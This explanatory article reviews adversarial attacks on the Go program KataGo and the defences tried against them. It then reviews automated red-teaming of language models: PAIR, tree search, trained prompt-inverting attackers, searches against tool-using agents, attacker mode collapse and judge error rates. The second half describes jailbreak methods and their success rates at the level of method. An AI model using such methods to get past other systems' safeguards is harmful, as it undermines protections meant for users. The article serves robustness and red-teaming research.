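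This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the network can count the same liberties two or three times as the totals pass around the loop, so a group close to capture looks very safe. A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play did little to train the network to use such a method. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea.

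There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in several positions by changing the colour of one or two stones, without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many KataGo networks evaluated the original and altered boards completely differently. Inside the network, the two positions produced clearly different activity in a few channels of one late layer, but no comparable difference in earlier layers.

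The role of convolution is less certain. The project's page *Vision transformer* reports that a Go program built on a transformer, which does not restrict information to neighbouring points in this way, is also vulnerable to the original cyclic attack. The error may still be double-counting, but it is evidently not limited to convolutional networks.

### More search helps less than one might expect

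The table gives the cyclic attacker's results against the unpatched KataGo. The attacker used 600 visits throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Against the patched version, the attacker won 100% of games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits. The figures in the last two rows are rough, because chance alone could move the win rate over fifty games by more than ten points either way. But KataGo still lost most of the games at ten million visits, when it was examining over 16,000 times as many positions as its opponent. Searching that deeply takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

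Searching more helps KataGo somewhat. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker while using 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

The final attacker had trained against deeper search and partly adapted to it. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo made its decisive mistake about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the games against shallower search. KataGo therefore had to search further ahead to detect the danger. In another test, the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

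Against the patched KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, the attacker won most often when it used between 128 and 600 visits. Searching beyond 600 visits did not help and may have hurt. This is expected if the attacker wins by exploiting a particular flaw, since a player that won by calculating better should improve with more search.

A more accurate model of KataGo does help the attacker, however. In the fifty games at a million visits, the attacker lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. It modeled KataGo as replying without search, so it sometimes delayed finishing a capture that KataGo was about to prevent. When Wang and colleagues had the attacker simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them, while one needed 100,000. A better attacker could therefore probably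 achieve higher win rates than those in the table.

### The attacker against beginners

Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors and a novice at Go, beat both attackers. According to the project's *Human games* page, he won two games against the cyclic attacker, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and two against the passing attacker, each by more than 250 points. The team also put the cyclic attacker on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

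These games were slightly unfair to the attacker, because its search still predicted that the human would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better prediction would have changed much, since the attackers often do poorly even against other versions of KataGo. As the cyclic attacker learned to beat strong networks, its win rate against the earliest and weakest network in its curriculum fell. That weak network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. The team's Go expert suspected that it was not recognizing the trap.

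### Other engines and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues then played the cyclic attacker against two other superhuman programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). In these games, the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 in the world. The attacker won by capturing rings, so KataGo is not the only program with this weakness. Wu also ran both programs on test positions and found that they misjudged rings badly. He thinks the win rates are low mainly because the attacker trained only against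 KataGo.

A person could use the attack against other programs much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, another author, is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to the Financial Times. He studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same public server, a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. He captured a ring in the fifteenth game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

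He even won after giving the server's program nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with this advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received two stones and extra time in an official match against KataGo in 2026. He won 2–1, according to the site Live in the Future.

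Pelrine's wins show that the method does not depend on access to KataGo's network during play. The trained attacker could run the network at every move, but Pelrine could not. Other players have since used the method against several engines, including ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Pelrine did need the attacker to find the weakness first. Enthusiasts and professionals had been practising and analysing games with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited it.

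## Did KataGo become safe once it was trained on the attacks?

KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic positions, in which a group of stones forms a ring, in December 2022. Within months it almost never lost to the original attacker, but researchers kept training new attackers that beat it. The researchers also built two stronger defences, and both failed. Training on an attack protected KataGo from that attack but not from others, most of which were new ways of capturing a ring.

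### KataGo's own defence

The developers changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from a position where a cyclic attack was already under way. They wrote these positions by hand, based on the attacker's games. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

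The original attacker's win rate fell steadily. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,154.9 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), about half as much as its original training. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

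This retraining took more compute for each gain in win rate than the attack on the undefended KataGo had. Wang and colleagues therefore thought that, after much more training on such positions, KataGo might take too much compute to exploit.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks that had trained on the attacks for longer. They retrained the attacker against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023 and report that the attacker's win rate rose from 0% back up to 92%. The 92% figure probably comes from games with fairly shallow search, since the retrained attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

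In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attacker to the training data. By May, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May network.

The table compares the attacks on KataGo's official networks. The last column gives all the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the target.

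| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% | 9% |

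The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues gave 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training compute.

The attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 2023 to 2024, but the attackers trained for different lengths of time and happened to find different versions of the attack, so the rise does not show that the defence made KataGo worse. The attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training, compared with 1,098 for the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network. There is no sign here of the steady increase in required training that Wang and colleagues had hoped for.

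A person could still use the new attacks. Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original method, copied the larger-ring attack and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The cyclic attack trained against that network was much harder to copy, and he made more than 20 attempts at 512 visits before he won with it.

### The gift attack

The gift attack depends on a rule called superko, not on rings. Superko prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier board position.

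The attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids it because the capture would recreate an earlier position. One of the attacker's groups, which had looked dead, is now alive, and KataGo loses. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves superko forbids, and giving away the stones would not help KataGo even without the rule.

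Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the cyclic attacker, which had not yet learned to capture rings. They hoped this would produce more varied attacks. The resulting attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play.

The gift attack did much worse once KataGo searched more than about 1,024 visits. KataGo can find the loss by searching only a few moves past the gift, whereas in a cyclic attack the decisive mistake can come long before the capture. Pelrine could make the gift attack work against KataGo with a single visit but not with 256 or 512. The weakness was also easy to fix. After KataGo's developers added gift positions to the training data, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network.

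The gift attack is therefore a smaller practical problem than the cyclic attack, but it shows that KataGo had at least one other serious flaw, which training on cyclic positions did not fix. That training probably did not cause the flaw either, since Wu, KataGo's creator, found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a much heavier defence. They started with the undefended 2022 network and trained it with 18% of its games against the cyclic attacker and the rest against itself. When its win rate stopped improving, they froze it and trained the attacker to beat the new version. They did this nine times.

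In each round, the target soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, and it remained easy to beat when it searched very little. The ninth attacker, trained against the final target, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine attackers captured rings of the target's stones. They differed mainly in the group they built inside the ring, which was very large in one round, small in others, and usually a small diamond for the last attacker. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can almost certainly beat all nine after learning to beat one, but the target had to learn each version separately.

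The ninth attacker built on the training of the eight before it, an advantage an outsider would lack. As a fairer test, the researchers trained two more attackers without using any of the intermediate targets. One started from the same early version as the gift attacker. Using less than 5% of the target's training compute, it discovered its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the original cyclic attacker and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

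These two attackers used 600 visits when they won at 512, so the team reduced the attackers' search to test whether the extra visits explained the wins. With 64 visits, these two and the gift attacker still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and with no search they won 13% to 29%.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits suggest that the nine rounds made the target's deep search much harder for a new attacker to beat. But the ninth attacker shows that the target still had a weakness at high visits, even though the two new attackers did not find it. They might have found it with more training, since the original attacker learned to beat deep search only late in its training.

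An unlucky attack run can also make a target look safer than it is. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets at 16 visits or more. A developer who had stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the defence had worked. The ninth attacker later beat all three targets, even at high visit counts.

The attacker also won 66% of games against KataGo's official December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. That network and the one the attacker had trained against had received different kinds of defensive training but still shared a weakness.

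The heavier defence made the target slightly worse at ordinary Go. With both networks at 4,096 visits, the undefended one won 66% of its games against the defended one. The defended network was still far stronger than any human.

### Three ways to define robustness

Tseng and colleagues wanted a standard that a Go program could meet without playing perfectly. They proposed three.

A program is *human-robust* against a set of opponents if a person of ordinary skill could not rescue it from its mistakes. In this test, an imaginary all-knowing observer can hand any of the program's decisions to such a person, who has no hindsight and does not know why the observer chose that moment. The program fails if there are moments when the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program. The observer picks the moments because otherwise the person would have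 to predict the program's failures or outplay it throughout the game. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's tendency to capture stones that are already dead.

None of the defended programs passes. An amateur could stop the cyclic attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. An amateur would also avoid the gift attack by not giving away the stones.

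*Training-compute robustness* measures how much compute it takes to train a successful attacker. For a program π and a number p between 0 and 1, it is

R(π, p) = min C(τ)

where C(τ) is the compute needed to train an attacker τ, and the minimum is over all attackers that beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games while using no more compute per move than π does. If p is 0.5, R can't exceed the compute used to train π, because anyone who repeats that training gets an equal player that wins half the games. An attacker who can simply copy the program's weights needs no training at all to reach 50%, so this measure makes more sense when the weights are secret.

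The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round target took 1,401 GPU-days to train. For p = 0.19, R is therefore at most that amount, or about 5% of the compute behind the target at 512 visits. An attack that took less compute would lower this bound.

*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The defended programs needed more extra search than this to beat the strongest attackers. They did better against the gift attacker and the two new attackers from the nine-round experiment, whose win rates fell quickly as the programs searched more.

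### Fixing an attack is cheap, but finding one is not

Over the nine rounds, training the target took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the target learned to beat the existing attacker in 8 GPU-days, while training the next attacker took 1,195.

This helps the defender in one way, because training against a known attack takes few resources. But a developer who wants to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it has to find the attack first, and so does the work of both sides, while an attacker needs to find only one attack that works.

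On average, each round took about 570 GPU-days to find an attack and 30 to defend against one. If there were a hundred versions of the cyclic attack and each needed its own round, the whole defence would take about 60,000 GPU-days at that rate, more than the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many versions there are, and training against one might fix several.

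The ratio of 18 is rough because the researchers stopped some attack runs for budget reasons before the attackers had become effective, and used about 420 GPU-days in round four on a curriculum stage they think was unnecessary.

The "less than 5%" figure compares the new attacker's compute with all the compute used to train the target, including KataGo's training before the experiment began. The defensive work alone, including the attackers used in it, took about 6,600 GPU-days by the paper's figures. The new attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, about 21% of that, which is still a clear advantage for the attacker, though a smaller one.

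Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers could find varied attacks more efficiently. Other options are to train against a population of different opponents, as AlphaStar did, or to keep updating the target while attackers learn to beat it.

### Why does the weakness survive retraining?

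Wu's explanation was that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* argues that researchers should look at eyes instead. If the network counts part of an eye again each time information travels round the ring, it may count two or more eyes for the group. Groups with that many eyes are almost always alive in the training games, whatever surrounds them, so the network would predict with near certainty that the ring was safe.

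If this happens because convolutional layers work locally, a different kind of network might avoid it. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits.

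With 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attacker retrained against it. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker. Pelrine also beat the transformer, and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

The attack on the transformer took a lot of compute. Retraining the attacker took 409 GPU-days, on top of the 2,223 already used to train the original attacker. Training the transformer itself took 563. The result is better evidence about what causes the weakness than about how much compute is needed to exploit it.

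An attacker learned to beat the transformer, which is strong evidence that convolution is not the sole cause of the weakness. The same attacker beat a small convolutional network trained in the same way as the transformer, so it was probably exploiting something the two kinds of network have in common.

A deeper transformer might still do better, because it would have more steps to work out how distant stones connect. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a slightly deeper one would help, since theirs misjudged rings even on small boards. In one position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

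Some evidence suggests that the type of network matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, which cut an attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% and more than halved the error in recognizing circular patterns. However, Tseng and colleagues say that an earlier version of the paper tested the network on a set of existing cyclic positions. KataGo's own defence also did well against existing attacks, so the hybrid would need to be tested against a newly trained attacker to show that it is more robust.

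The other main explanation is that self-play gives a program too narrow a range of experience. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If it can't attack a ring, it won't learn to defend one. The transformer experiment fits this explanation, because the transformer also learned by self-play and became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it got better at Go.

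But a lack of examples can't fully explain the failures. The nine-round target played many games in which recognizing a ring decided the result, and it still failed when the details changed. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says a human can often grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas a neural network seems to need examples of most of the variations.

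His example is a rule of thumb for eyes. If the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning it will not keep the group alive. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. A network that has learned the rule from millions of normal positions keeps applying it to rings. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it once someone explains it.

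I find this combined explanation the most convincing.

Networks learn shortcuts that work for ordinary groups, and self-play produces too few rings to correct them. Convolution may make some of these shortcuts easier to learn, but a transformer can evidently learn them too.

### KataGo in 2026

Wu says in the same interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but he describes the problem as "still unsolved" from a research perspective. Groups can differ in their liberties and eyes, and several can fight at once, which creates too many combinations to cover by hand. He expects that some large ring with the right details will still fool the network. The interview may be somewhat older than its publication date, since the interviewer places the attack research only a year or two earlier.

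KataGo's networks have changed a good deal since Tseng and colleagues attacked them. In May 2024 the project introduced a larger design, which the researchers did not test because their software would have needed extra work to run it. By July 2026, according to KataGo's training site, the strongest reliably rated network was a still larger one released that April. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, KataGo also released a major new transformer-based design in the summer of 2026, which gives stronger analysis at essentially the same speed.

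As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a new attacker against any of these networks. The switch to transformers is no reason to assume the networks are safe, given how Tseng and colleagues' transformer performed, although that transformer was a much weaker player trained with far less compute. KataGo's published ratings don't show whether the networks are safe either, because they come only from games between KataGo networks.

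## How does one language model search for failures in another?

Most methods that use one language model to search for failures in another follow the same loop. A researcher sets a goal, such as getting the target to reveal private data. The attacker writes an input, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker receives the score, often along with the answer, which helps it write a better input. If the attacker is being trained, the score is also the reward used to adjust its weights.

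### Where the loop can go wrong

An attacker with a vague goal can end up searching narrowly. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that an attacker rewarded by a general content-safety classifier may learn only to elicit profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other harms. They instead described each goal in words and had a large language model expand the descriptions into detailed instructions for the attacker. For some goals, the expansion changed the meaning so much that the attacker pursued something other than what the final test measured, and it never succeeded.

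The attacker also has to write attacks when asked, and models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse to do so. Panfilov and colleagues trained 22 models further to remove their refusals before using them as attackers, so that refusals would not be mistaken for lack of skill. Padmakumar and colleagues made their model an effective attacker without removing its safety training.

How the researcher sets up the target model affects its answers. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same standing safety instructions to make the comparison fair, so the success rates they report may differ from those an attacker would get against the deployed products.

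The judge can count a harmless answer as a success or miss a real success. Both errors matter more when the attacker learns from the judge's verdicts.

### Generating questions and filtering the answers

The simplest method leaves out the feedback. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted Gopher to write half a million opening questions and put each one to the chatbot. A smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, then flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

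A low success rate is no obstacle when questions are this easy to generate. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in an earlier set written by paid human testers, so the method found failures that ordinary users might run into. The researchers also listed the 100 phrases most likely to make an answer offensive, and 37 of them did not appear in the human testers' data.

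Perez and colleagues looked for other failures by changing the attacker's instructions and the filter. They found that 1,709 of the half million answers contained a run of 13 words copied from the training data. They had the attacker write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 answers gave one. Some were real numbers in the wrong context, such as a hospital's number that the chatbot gave as its own. To look for bias, they generated group names and question templates, combined them, and compared how often the chatbot's answers about each group were offensive. They also ran whole conversations and found that offensive answers became more common as an adversarial exchange went on.

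Perez and colleagues tried to get more failures per question by feeding the results back to the attacker. They first gave it successful questions as examples to imitate, then trained it on those questions, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning got an offensive answer more than 40% of the time, but the attacker's questions mostly repeated one theme that worked, with 78% of them mentioning being invisible.

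### Refining an attack from one attempt to the next

A capable model can also use feedback without further training. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PAIR, in which the attacker gets a goal and general instructions on persuasion. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The earlier attempts stay in the attacker's context, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

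Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations for each goal, with at most three attempts in each, so the method relied heavily on fresh starts and never used more than 90 queries. The attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model less capable than GPT-4. Across 100 harmful requests, it succeeded on 88% against the open chatbot Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Its successes against GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average.

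These targets are now old, but PAIR's low query count still matters. An earlier automated attack, which used the target's weights to search for effective strings of characters, took about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna. PAIR's prompts were in ordinary language, and many also worked on other models. Of the prompts that broke GPT-4, 44% also broke Gemini Pro.

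*Tree of Attacks* (2023) extends PAIR with branching and pruning. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. Suppose the search keeps four prompts and the attacker rewrites each in two ways. A language model first discards any of the eight rewrites that no longer match the goal, which saves queries to the target. The target answers the rest, the judge scores each answer on a scale up to 10, and the search keeps the four best prompts for the next round. Panfilov and colleagues compared four prompted methods and found that PAIR and tree search did better overall than the other two with the same number of queries.

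### Training a model to work backwards

A prompted attacker has to search afresh for every goal. Training moves most of that cost to the beginning, after which the attacker can write prompts for a new goal directly. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model that takes a desired response and produces a prompt likely to cause it. They trained the attacker to maximize

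E[ log p_m(y | x) ] + β₁·H(p_θ) − β₂·H(p_θ, p_m)

The desired response is y, the prompt is x, and p_m(y | x) is the probability that the target responds to x with y. The attacker, p_θ, assigns a probability to each prompt given y. E is the average over desired responses and the attacker's prompts for them, so the first term measures the attacker's success. H(p_θ) is the attacker's entropy, the average of −log p_θ(x | y), which is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many prompts. H(p_θ, p_m) is the average of −log p_m(x), which is high when the prompts are improbable as text, so subtracting it discourages gibberish. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency count.

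If both weights are 1, the ideal attacker follows Bayes' rule. It writes each prompt x with probability proportional to p_m(y | x)·p_m(x), so it favours prompts that are both natural and likely to produce the response y.

The researchers train the attacker in three stages. First, they run the target on ordinary prompts, collect its responses, and train the attacker to predict each prompt from its response. This is easy because they can generate as many examples as they want. The resulting attacker writes prompts on the right topic, but these often fail to produce the desired response. In the second stage, the attacker writes several prompts for each desired response, and the researchers train it to prefer those that make the response more probable. This requires the target's probabilities, so black-box access is not enough. The third stage repeats the second with a penalty for prompts similar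 to those from earlier rounds.

Li and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter attackers against Llama 3.1 8B, a target of the same size. For harmful requests, they aimed for a response that began by agreeing, and used a judge to check that harmful content followed. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded within 25 attempts on 50 requests after the first two stages. The last two columns differ in the conversations used for the first stage.

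| Target | Real users' conversations | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

Li and colleagues ran the synthetic version because real conversations may include jailbreaks that people wrote. Without those conversations, the attacker still beat its training target every time, but it lost most of its success against the closed models. Much of the success that transferred to those models may therefore have come from people's jailbreaks rather than the attacker's own search.

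Reinforcement learning helped most where the target had learned to refuse. On harmful requests, the first stage alone succeeded 42% of the time. When the goal was to elicit an exact harmful sentence, the second stage raised success from 2.6% to 98.8%. Li and colleagues also report getting the target to endorse common misconceptions 85% of the time, but the first stage alone had already reached 82%.

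A much smaller attacker, with one billion parameters, learned to elicit the exact sentences in every case and the harmful behaviours in 84% of cases. A later section covers how far such small attackers can go against much more capable targets.

Padmakumar and colleagues wanted an attacker that could pursue goals it had never trained on. For each goal, a large model wrote a list of criteria for judging success. The attacker, also with eight billion parameters, received a reward of −0.2 for output in the wrong format, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a success. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on the new kinds. The attacker's skill evidently carried over only in part, though the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the new goals also had different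 judges.

### Searching through conversations and actions

Many language models now use software tools, so a failure can be an action the target takes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes an automated search for such failures. The attacker can either converse with the target or change one piece of material that the target reads, such as a web page, a file or a tool's response. After each attempt, the attacker chooses what to try next based on the outcome and the available record of the target's actions.

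A long search can find an input that works only once or only in one setting. To check for this, the researchers freeze the ideas the attacker has found and allow it one attack on each new case. The test shows whether the search found a reusable weakness, much as Pelrine's wins without a computer did in Go.

Conversations are harder to search than single prompts because the number of possible exchanges grows exponentially with length. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) addresses this by combining search with training. The attacker model tries several continuations at each turn. The method uses three tests to discard poor branches, then trains the attacker on the remaining conversations with reinforcement learning.

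### Why trained attackers settle on one style

An attacker that maximizes its expected success gains nothing by varying its attacks. Suppose one style of attack works 60% of the time and another 50%. If the attacker uses the first style for a share q of its attempts and the second for the rest, its success rate is 0.5 + 0.1q, which is highest when q is 1. The best policy therefore drops the second style completely, even though that style works nearly as well and may expose a different weakness. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

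Training can improve the attacker gradually. In one common method, the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each attack gets a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 attacks out of 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the attacker more likely to write attacks like the successful ones. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

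Tava (2026) measured the loss of diversity among attacks in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. A sentence encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava calculated the average distance between attacks written for the same goal. Over three training runs, this distance fell by 37% to 39%, while the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from almost nothing to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that present the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. The attacks also became longer, which may explain part of the fall in distance, since longer texts tend to lie closer together. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell by 28% to 32%.

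In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested whether an attacker stays varied when the target learns to resist the attack it uses most. Retraining the target seems to have delayed the loss of diversity without preventing it. After 12 updates, the attacker facing a frozen target had kept 50% of its original diversity and the one facing an adapting target had kept 89%. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Even the delay is uncertain, because Tava ran each condition once and the two attackers already differed before the first update to the target.

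By the end of both runs, more than 80% of the attacks opened with the same four words. In the run with the adapting target, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time late in training, compared with 52% for the others. The attacker had largely stopped using other attacks, even though they still worked about half the time. Tava thinks rewarding only success probably caused this narrowing, but did not test a different reward.

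### How researchers reward variety

The oldest way to keep an attacker's prompts varied is to penalize it for drifting too far from the model it started as. Perez and colleagues found that weakening this penalty gave more successes but less variety. Another way is to reward the attacker for making its prompts differ from one another. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports that, without such a reward, its attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts.

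*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) splits the search into two steps. A language model first writes many different attack goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then trains on these goals and earns extra reward for attacks that differ from its past attempts.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to that attack's reward, instead of training it to maximize expected reward. In the two-style example, the attacker would use the first style about 55% of the time and the second about 45%.

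The penalty in Li and colleagues' third stage discourages attackers from reusing a known strategy. The first-round attacker often learned to ask the target to repeat the desired text. Once that strategy was penalized, attackers in later rounds found others, such as writing an introduction that the text would naturally follow. In a test on ordinary passages, the attackers from four rounds together were slightly less successful on average than the first-round attacker alone, but their best result from several prompts was better. Combining them therefore suits someone who can make many attempts and needs only one to work.

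Rewarding variety can also make training less stable. In experiments by Padmakumar and colleagues, a diversity reward sometimes produced a more varied attacker that did better on new goals, but some runs ended with very poor attackers.

Variety among attacks is also hard to define. In Tava's first study, at most 21% of the final attacks for a goal were near-duplicates, even though the attacks had become much more similar in meaning. In one run, the attacks became more evenly spread across broad strategies while those within each strategy grew more alike. None of these measures counts distinct weaknesses in the target. The nine Go attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained, for example, built different shapes but all captured rings.

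### What the judge contributes

Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 prompts and answers, about half of them jailbreaks, using the majority verdict of three experts as the standard.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier based on Llama 13B | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Fixed rules | 80% | 23% | 16% |
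| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Classifier based on BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because they preferred missing some jailbreaks to flagging harmless answers. At these error rates, if half of a set of answers were jailbreaks, the measured success rate would be about 30% with Llama Guard and about 55% with GPT-4. Success rates from studies that use different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

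False alarms are more serious when a search makes repeated attempts, because a search that stops at the first reported success may stop at a false one. With a 7% error rate and independent errors, 90 attempts would almost always produce at least one false success. PAIR's success rate of zero against Claude 2 suggests that Llama Guard makes far fewer such errors on plain refusals.

A better judge does not necessarily produce better attacks. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied only the judge that gave feedback during the search, keeping the final judge the same. More capable search judges gave verdicts closer to the final judge's and were better at identifying the most promising prompt. The success rate of the top-ranked prompt (ASR@1) therefore rose with the search judge's capability, but the rate at which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded (ASR@25) hardly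 changed.

Suppose 2 of 25 prompts work. ASR@25 counts this as a success however the judge ranks them, while ASR@1 does so only if the judge ranks one of those two first. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that an expensive judge is unnecessary during the search, since a researcher can sort the attempts afterwards. But someone who can use only one prompt and can't check the results still needs a good judge.

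This experiment tested only PAIR, with two fairly small attackers. In a tree search, the judge also determines which prompts go on to the next round, so its mistakes could affect the results more.

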